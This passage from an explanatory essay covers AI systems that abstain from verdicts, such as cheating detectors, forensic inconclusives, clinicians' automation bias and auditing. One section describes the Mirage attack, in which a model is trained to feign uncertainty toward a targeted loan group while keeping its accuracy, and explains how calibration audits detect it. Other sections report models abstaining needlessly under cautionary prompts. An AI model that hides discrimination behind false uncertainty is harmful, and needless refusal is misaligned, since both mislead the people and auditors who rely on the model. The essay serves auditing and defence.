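The margin depends on K because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The paper's step-by-step algorithm omits this correction, so code that follows it would not have the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove.

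Confirming a low error rate takes many cases. A system tested at a single threshold would need about 3,000 accusations with known outcomes, none of them false, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of its accusations are false. Few universities or shops have that many cases.

The guarantee assumes that:

- the calibration cases and the later cases come from the same population
- the model and its settings stay the same
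- someone chose the candidate thresholds before seeing the results
- the labels in the calibration set are correct.

The guaranteed error rate assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it, and enforcement will often break that assumption. Students who cheat change their methods once they learn what the software detects, and the population changes when a detector moves from a university where 10% of students cheat to one where 1% do. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers. A system could meet a 2% target overall even if 10% of its accusations against non-native speakers were wrong.

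Another kind of guarantee limits unnecessary abstention. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, monitor a model's working for 102 phrases that suggest missing information, and stop the model if the phrases become too frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on a set of answerable questions and record the highest density the phrases reach in each. They use these densities to choose a limit that the working on a new answerable question has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding.

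A developer can set this limit without any examples of unanswerable questions, which helps because nobody can foresee every way a question might be defective. The researchers needed such examples only once, to compile the list of phrases by comparing models' working on 400 maths problems with their working on unanswerable versions of them. However, the guarantee doesn't cover how many unanswerable questions the system will catch. It also holds only if new questions resemble the calibration questions, a condition that Xie and colleagues note real deployments rarely meet.

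### Confidence inside the model

Language models already have something like a confidence threshold for answering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, corrected for overconfidence, was about 77%.

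This caution led GPT-4o to give up about 340 right answers to avoid about 230 wrong ones. In the first round, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. In the second, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on the rest. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt included a warning that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed it in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the model's internal activity on questions where it was very sure of its answer and on questions where it was less sure, then calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made it less confident. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence and 7.0% at the highest. The accuracy of the answers it gave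 changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is good evidence that these models abstain partly because of an internal measure of confidence. It also means a developer can greatly change how often a model abstains without making it much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models what confidence threshold to use. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. A reworded instruction worked much better. An operator who tells a model to give a verdict only above 95% confidence should therefore check that it does so.

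### A separate check for contradictions

Working on a main task may cause a model to miss a problem with the evidence. Besides removing figures from their tax cases, Sadowski and Chudziak added contradictions. In one case, the facts include both a statement that Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly and a statement that they file separately. The four models that were best at ordinary tax cases abstained on only 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones. They usually gave the answer to the original case without indicating that anything was wrong.

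The researchers then asked the same models in a separate request whether the facts were complete and consistent. These four models now detected 75% to 83% of the contradictions. When the system used this check to block the answer, all six models abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases. The check lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points.

The system worked only because it ignored most of the check's warnings. In the ordinary cases, the models flagged a necessary fact as missing 80% of the time, often because a strict reader could ask for a detail such as the taxpayer's age. Blocking those answers too would have made the system nearly useless. For accusations, a similar check could use a narrow question, such as whether any document places the suspect somewhere else at the time, because the answer to a general question about whether the evidence is complete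 would almost always be "no".

### Abstaining too often

A general instruction to be careful can also make a model abstain too often. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence. The model abstained on 32% of the claims with an ordinary prompt and on 84% with one that encouraged abstention. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 40% because it declined to judge many claims that the evidence settled.

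One method tests whether an answer comes from the evidence or from the model's memory. It creates three versions of the question and documents, replacing the names with invented ones, and asks the model again with each version. If the documents say that Anna Smith runs a company and the method renames her Elian Voss, a model that relies on the documents should now answer "Elian Voss". If too few of the new answers match the original, after accounting for the changed names, the system abstains. With this method, GPT-5.1 abstained on 35% of the FEVER claims, and its accuracy rose slightly to 66%. On another set, with missing or misleading evidence, its abstention rate rose from 5% to 70%.

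A model that learns to abstain in one field may not do so in another. For example, a model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday may still be too ready to call someone a thief. Sadowski and Chudziak cite a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can teach models to abstain but that the skill generalises only partly beyond the training material. Similarly, the early stages of Tülu 3's training improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when the context left out a necessary fact, perhaps because the training data had few examples of that kind.

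### What accusations need

Most of these tests use questions that nobody could answer from the information given, or that require facts the model may not know. Accusations are different because they usually have a true answer, and the evidence often points towards it. If a student is 85% likely to have cheated, "cheated" will usually be the right answer, and an ordinary benchmark would mark it correct. But a university that requires a probability of 95% should not accept that verdict.

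The closest work is probably *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), in which a language model breaks a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model checks each condition against the evidence. The system supports the claim only if the evidence supports every essential condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them. Otherwise, it reports that there is not enough information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* treats wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one, just as a false accusation is often worse than a miss.

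An accusation of theft also has several essential conditions, such as that money is missing, that Leila took it and that she had no permission. But the researchers' method bases its overall confidence on whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence, so strong proof that money is missing could hide weak proof that Leila took it. For an accusation, it should instead use the condition with the weakest evidence. Their method also doesn't penalize abstention, so only a separate target for coverage stops the system from abstaining every time.

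### A proposal for training data and rewards

One untested way to train a model for cheating cases would be to write several versions of each case file. The first version would contain strong evidence about the student, such as a message in which he arranges to buy the essay. The second would leave the message out. The third would replace it with a group statistic that makes guilt just as probable, and the last would contain drafts that clear him. Because the versions share almost all their wording, the model could not learn to abstain whenever a file sounds like an accusation.

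The files could come from closed cases where later evidence settled what happened, and from invented cases where the developer can calculate the exact probability. They should include students whom nobody suspected, since a model trained only on suspects would learn too high a base rate. The people who judge whether a file contains enough evidence should not know the outcome.

For a university that accuses above 95% and clears below 50%, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the rewards could be:

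| Model's verdict | Student cheated | Student did not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheated" | +1 | −19 |
| "Did not cheat" | −1 | +1 |
| No verdict | 0 | 0 |

An accusation earns p − 19 × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.95. Clearing the student earns (1 − p) − p on average, which is positive only when p is below 0.5. The model would also state a probability that the student cheated, and the developer would subtract the Brier score of that probability. Both limits would stay the same, because the Brier score doesn't depend on the verdict.

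These rewards would still teach the model to accuse people on bare statistical evidence. In the exam hall where 96 of 100 students copied, accusing everyone gains 96 points and loses 4 × 19 = 76, for a total of 20, while giving no verdict scores zero. If the university rejects such evidence, the developer has to build that into the rewards, for example by deducting 19 points for any accusation when the file contains no evidence about the individual, even if the student is guilty. The model would then do best to state a probability of 96%, explain that it comes from the group, and give no verdict.

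The rewards already discourage needless abstention, since a model that withholds a verdict at p = 0.99 gives up an expected 0.8 points. But the TruthRL results suggest this may not be enough. It would be safer to train the model mainly to give accurate probabilities and apply the 95% and 50% limits outside the model, where the university can adjust them.

The developer could also give the model a small bonus for naming the evidence most likely to change its answer, which is easy to grade when the developer has removed that evidence from the file. The bonus should be available for verdicts as well as abstentions. If only abstentions could earn a bonus of 0.2, for example, the model would abstain more often, because the limit for accusing would rise from 95% to 96% and the limit for clearing would fall from 50% to 40%.

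Finally, the university could check how often the finished system withholds a verdict in clear cases. Suppose it sets aside 99 files with strong evidence of guilt and sorts them by the model's probability of guilt. If new files of this kind resemble the old ones, a new file has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the fifth-lowest. If that score is 0.97, the 0.95 limit will rarely block a well-supported accusation. If it is 0.80, the system will abstain on more of these cases than the university wanted. The university would then need a better model or more staff to review them, because lowering the limit to 0.80 would lead to more false accusations.

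## Auditing a system that is allowed to abstain

A detector that gives no verdict on its hardest cases can have a very low error rate and still be of little use. Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for years because firearms examiners can also decline to give a verdict. An examiner compares the microscopic marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or "inconclusive".

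### Three error rates from one set of answers

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes one of the largest tests of firearms examiners, run by the FBI Laboratory. The Laboratory sent specimens to 173 volunteers from other laboratories, using guns and ammunition that make comparisons difficult. Neither the examiners nor the staff in contact with them knew which specimens matched, but the examiners knew they were in a study.

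For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 identifications and 961 eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times. For bullets from the same gun, they made 1,076 identifications and 41 eliminations, with 288 inconclusives. The error rates depend heavily on how we score the inconclusives.

| Inconclusives count as | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
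| Correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Neither (left out) | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 329 of 1,405 (23%) |

Monson and colleagues divide the false identifications by all the answers, as in the first row. They say that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be wrong. Some bullets arrive corroded, dirty or crushed, and an examiner who declines to guess about them is doing the job properly.

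But this way of scoring rewards examiners for avoiding difficult comparisons. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, point out that a method that always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero but gives a court no information.

Leaving out inconclusives can produce even stranger results. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on differences in microscopic marks. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) looked separately at examiners who never made such eliminations in the FBI study. These examiners' false positive rate for bullets was 0.4% when inconclusives were counted as correct and 100% when they were left out, because their only verdicts on non-matching bullets were mistaken identifications.

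### When "inconclusive" is a mistake

In 2020 Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed judging each inconclusive answer by whether the evidence was good enough for a verdict. A panel of experts could decide this, or researchers could use the majority answer in a study. Answering "inconclusive" would then count as an error for a clear match but not for a crushed bullet.

A study that followed Dror and Scurich's proposal could mark a correct answer as an error, because the majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints in which examiners reported a match 45 times when the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

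Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, recalculated error rates from several earlier studies. According to a summary by CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre that led the work, they suggested treating inconclusives as eliminations and calculating separate error rates for the examiner and the whole process. Treating inconclusives as eliminations in the FBI study gives an error rate of 0.7% for different guns and 23% for the same gun. This method suits a court that only wants to know whether the examiner linked the suspect's gun to the crime. But it gives examiners credit for eliminations they did not make, which matters to a defendant whose gun they could have ruled out.

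Swofford and colleagues think that no pair of error rates can settle the argument. They would publish the numbers of identifications, eliminations and inconclusives for both matching and non-matching pairs. They also distinguish how well a method works in general from whether an examiner followed it in a particular case. An unjustified "inconclusive" is then a failure to follow the method, even though it asserts nothing false. Reed, writing for the US standards institute NIST, reports that the Texas Forensic Science Commission has set up a working group to put the recommendations into practice.

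Luby and Kadane tried to estimate how many inconclusives are due to the examiner and how many to the evidence. Suppose eight examiners each make the same four comparisons, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave all of those answers, the examiners are the likely cause. If all eight gave them about the same comparison, the evidence is. Real results fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate

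examiner share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance),

where the first variance measures how much examiners differ in their tendency to answer "inconclusive", and the second measures how much the comparisons differ in their tendency to receive that answer.

For fingerprints from different people, the examiner share was 20%. For bullets from different guns, it was 87% among examiners who made eliminations based on microscopic marks. If we count that share of their inconclusives as failures, they failed on about 51% of these comparisons, although their reported error rate was 0.8%.

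The share measures disagreement, so it can miss a mistake that everyone makes. If all examiners were too cautious about the same bullets, the formula would attribute their abstentions to the bullets. The idea is still useful for auditing AI. If one model abstains on files that several others decide correctly, the evidence in the files is probably not the reason it abstains.

### What an abstention reveals

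An inconclusive answer can itself be evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. Only six of their 1,429 definite verdicts were wrong. They answered "inconclusive" in 6.5% of comparisons where the cartridge cases came from the same gun and 35.9% where they came from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore between five and six times as likely when the guns were different. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive answer would raise the probability of different guns to about 85%.

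Luby and Kadane say prosecutors may present inconclusive results as evidence of guilt, which would be the opposite of what those results indicate here. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose them to the defence. But in the fingerprint data that Luby and Kadane analysed, examiners were about twice as likely to reach no verdict when the prints matched as when they didn't. Anyone who wants to use an abstention as evidence therefore has to measure how often that particular method abstains when the true answer is yes and when it is no.

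Examiners may also abstain more when they know they are being tested. Houston's forensic laboratory mixes mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work, but they sometimes recognise them. A 2025 paper by Scurich and members of the laboratory, as reported by Undark (2026), found that examiners seemed more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted a mock case. A study that examiners know about may therefore understate how often they make mistakes in real cases, especially if it counts inconclusives as correct.

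### False uncertainty about unwanted customers

The owner of an AI system might also have a reason to make it abstain. Suppose a lender wants to avoid young applicants with low credit scores. If it refused them all, a regulator might notice. The lender could instead label them "uncertain" and send them to a review so slow that many give up.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how a lender could build this into a model. Their attack, called Mirage, gives the model extra training with two goals. For most people, the model learns to predict as accurately as it can. For the targeted group, it learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a slight preference for the right one. With C possible answers, the training aims for a probability of

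ε + (1 − ε) / C

on the right answer, where ε sets how strong the preference is. For a loan that the applicant will or won't repay, C is 2. With ε at 0.2, the model aims for 60% confidence in the right answer. If the lender sends everyone below 70% to review, nearly all of the targeted applicants will go there.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this on loan records, targeting people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and about 94% for the targeted group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

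The auditor can detect the attack by checking the model's calibration on a reference dataset, a set of cases with known outcomes. The model will be right far more often than its confidence suggests.

The result is less clear when the targeted applicants share a confidence level with applicants for whom that confidence is accurate. Suppose the model reports 60% confidence for 500 applicants. That confidence is accurate for 400 of them, and the model predicts 240 of those cases correctly. The other 100 applicants are targeted, and the model predicts 94 of their cases correctly. Altogether, 334 of the 500 predictions are correct, or about 67%, which is only about seven points above the stated confidence. For the targeted applicants alone, the gap is 34 points.

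The loan test probably shows the same effect. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points at the confidence level where Mirage had put the targeted group, but the whole model's average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%. Confidential Guardian, the check that Rabanser and colleagues designed, therefore tests each confidence level separately.

### Checking a model without seeing it

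A lender usually won't want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor can't simply trust the figures the lender reports. Confidential Guardian uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove to another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else.

The lender first commits to its model, so that the lender can't change it later and the auditor can't read it. The lender then runs the model on the auditor's reference cases and proves that each output came from the committed model, and that it correctly sorted the outputs by confidence and compared them with the true outcomes. The auditor learns only whether the gap between outputs and outcomes is below an agreed limit at every confidence level.

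For the loan model, this took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a model that estimates age from a face, Rabanser and colleagues report 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so 10,000 images would take more than five weeks. Large language models have far more parameters, so the method is probably impractical for them at present.

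The check also fails if the reference cases don't include enough of the targeted people. The targeted group made up about 2% of the loan records, so a random set of 1,000 would contain only about 22 of them. An auditor who suspects discrimination should add more people from the groups most likely to suffer it. A lender can also use a higher ε, which makes the attack milder and harder to detect but separates the targeted group less clearly from everyone else.

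A failed calibration check doesn't prove bad intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident, and a pass doesn't rule out discrimination. The lender could apply a stricter confidence threshold to some people after the model has run, or review their applications more slowly. It could also collect less information about a group, so that even a calibrated model's predictions about its members would be uncertain and they would still end up in the queue.

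### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can harm a group even when nobody intends it to. Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that withholding the least confident predictions generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

Suppose a moderation classifier has learned to treat a certain slur as strong evidence of abuse. The slur appears in 1,000 posts by the general public and in 100 posts by people who often use it about themselves. The classifier then starts to abstain when its confidence is low.

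| | General public | People who use the slur about themselves | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before abstention | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 960 of 1,100 (87%) |
| Right after abstention | 850 of 870 (98%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 870 of 920 (95%) |

The company sees its accuracy rise from 87% to 95%, but the gap between the groups almost doubles, from 30 points to 58. For the general public, the classifier had low confidence in most of its mistakes, so abstaining removed them. For the smaller group, the slur made the classifier confident in most of its mistakes. It was less confident about the posts it got right, so abstaining removed more of those.

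Jones and colleagues explain the effect through the margin, which is a prediction's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins near zero, so its effect depends on how many confident right and wrong predictions remain. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explains that a group's accuracy before any abstention strongly indicates how large the disparity will become.

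Jones and colleagues trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest error instead of the average. When the groups had equal accuracy before abstention, abstention worked well. This suggests making accuracy equal across groups before letting a model abstain. To use this training method, though, the developer needs to know which groups to protect and, often, which training cases belong to them.

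In 2022, Abhin Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in systems that predict a number instead of a class. They proposed that every group's predictions should get more accurate as the system abstains more. This requirement would rule out the moderation example but still let a system send 40% of one group to review and 5% of another. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage for future research.

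### When clinicians learn that the AI has abstained

When a system abstains, a person usually decides the case, and researchers often assume that the person will decide as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

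Every clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some. For the second group, the software withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to make the test more realistic, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The figures below cover both groups' decisions, but only in cases where the software would withhold the prediction from the second group.

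| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 11 more after the AI abstained than when they worked without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not.

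Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition. After the three cases without AI, clinicians in this group had to confirm that an abstaining model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a simple explanation was apparently not enough. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one, so that a clinician who saw a prediction of likely pneumonia and none for heart failure thought of pneumonia first. An earlier study of wildlife conservation, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, found that deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

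Among clinicians who had used AI tools at work, the rate of missed treatments was only two percentage points higher after an abstention than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Everyone saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. The study was also an online survey, which puts less pressure on clinicians than a hospital ward does.

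If a system reports that a student probably copied one essay and gives no verdict on another, a person reviewing the accusations may assume the second essay is clean, or may suspect it because the system did not clear it. Estimating the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule therefore requires tests with reviewers who know that the system abstained. They may perform worse than they would without any AI.

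### Five checks for a university

Suppose a university uses a system that accuses students whose probability of guilt is above 95%, clears those below 50% and sends the rest to review. An auditor could check it in five ways.

**Results by group.** For each group, such as non-native speakers or autistic students, the auditor counts how many guilty and innocent students the system accused, cleared or sent to review. These counts give the group's coverage and selective risk, and show whether the errors are false accusations or misses. The rates are less certain for small groups. Even if all 60 accusations in a group were correct, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 5%.

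**Calibration near the limits.** Average calibration over all essays is a poor guide to the cases that matter most, because the system may be nearly certain about the majority. The auditor should look closely at probabilities just above and below 95%, and again around 50%. If only 85% of students given a 97% probability of guilt are guilty, the system is making too many false accusations. If 99% of those given a 90% probability are guilty, it is sending clear cases to review, perhaps on purpose. Near 95%, the measured share of guilty students has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way with 100 cases, and about two with 400.

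The auditor follows a random sample of abstained cases through review and records what the reviewer decided, what new evidence turned up and how long the student waited. The auditor should tell some reviewers that the system abstained and give others similar files that don't mention it. If the two groups' decisions differ, knowing about the abstention is affecting them.

The system should also record why it abstained. *Blind testing in firearms*, an account of a quality control programme, describes a similar rule under which an examiner must explain every inconclusive result and a second examiner checks it. An auditor can test an AI system's explanation directly. If the recorded reason is that the student's drafts are missing, the auditor can add drafts that settle the matter and see whether the system then gives a verdict.

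The auditor runs the same student's file through the system several times, changing the order of the documents, the student's name, or the question (from "Did he cheat?" to "Is this his own work?"). The verdict should stay the same. Switching from "cheated" to "did not cheat" is much worse than switching from "cheated" to no verdict, so the auditor should count the two separately. The auditor should also vary the penalty stated in the prompt. If the system abstains only when the penalty is expulsion, it may be applying a sensible higher threshold, but its stated probability of guilt should not change.

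An auditor can test the system with **planted cases**, which are files for which the auditor already knows the truth. Some should contain strong evidence of guilt or innocence, some should lack a necessary document, and some should make guilt probable only through a group statistic. The system is too cautious if it abstains on all of them, and is ignoring gaps in the evidence if it never abstains. Houston's experience suggests that the files must look ordinary to the system and the staff who review them. They should describe invented students so that no real person is accused by mistake.

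### The people nobody investigates

Even a careful audit may not reveal how many guilty people the system cleared. Suppose the university checks essays from 10,000 students. The system accuses 300, sends 700 to review and clears 9,000. Investigations find 480 cheats, 270 among the accused and 210 among those reviewed, but nobody investigates the 9,000 who were cleared.

If 1% of the cleared students cheated, the system missed 90 cheaters, and the university caught 480 of 570, or 84%. If 10% of them cheated, the system missed 900, and the university caught only 35%. The university's records would be the same in both cases. Meta's precision figures also don't show how many cases were missed.

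The most direct solution is to investigate a random sample of the people the system cleared. If the university checked 300 of the 9,000 and found three cheats, its best estimate would be 90 misses, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 260, which is still wide but rules out 900.

Such checks burden people against whom there is no evidence. A university could reduce the burden by asking the sampled students to discuss their essays for ten minutes and promising not to punish anyone for what it learned. Police can't reasonably question random members of the public to find out whether a face search missed them. They could instead test the software with photos of volunteers, or check whether the search had returned the right person in crimes they later solved through fingerprints or DNA. Solved crimes may be easier than unsolved ones, so the second test would probably make the software look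 better than it is.

The outcomes of investigated cases can be misleading too. An investigator who knows that the system gave a verdict against a student may look harder for evidence and read it less charitably, so a confirmed verdict may partly reflect the system's influence. Some innocent students may also accept a small penalty to avoid a hearing. For the audit, someone who doesn't know the system's output should rejudge a sample of files.

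The missing outcomes can also affect the next version of the system. If the university investigates non-native speakers more often, it will find more cheats among them, even if they cheat no more than anyone else. If a developer then trains the system on those records and treats every student who wasn't investigated as innocent, the new version will rate non-native speakers as more likely to cheat. The random sample also helps with this problem, because it shows how common cheating is among students the system did not single out. Without one, the university can report that it found 480 cheats, but it should not claim to know what share of cheats it catches.
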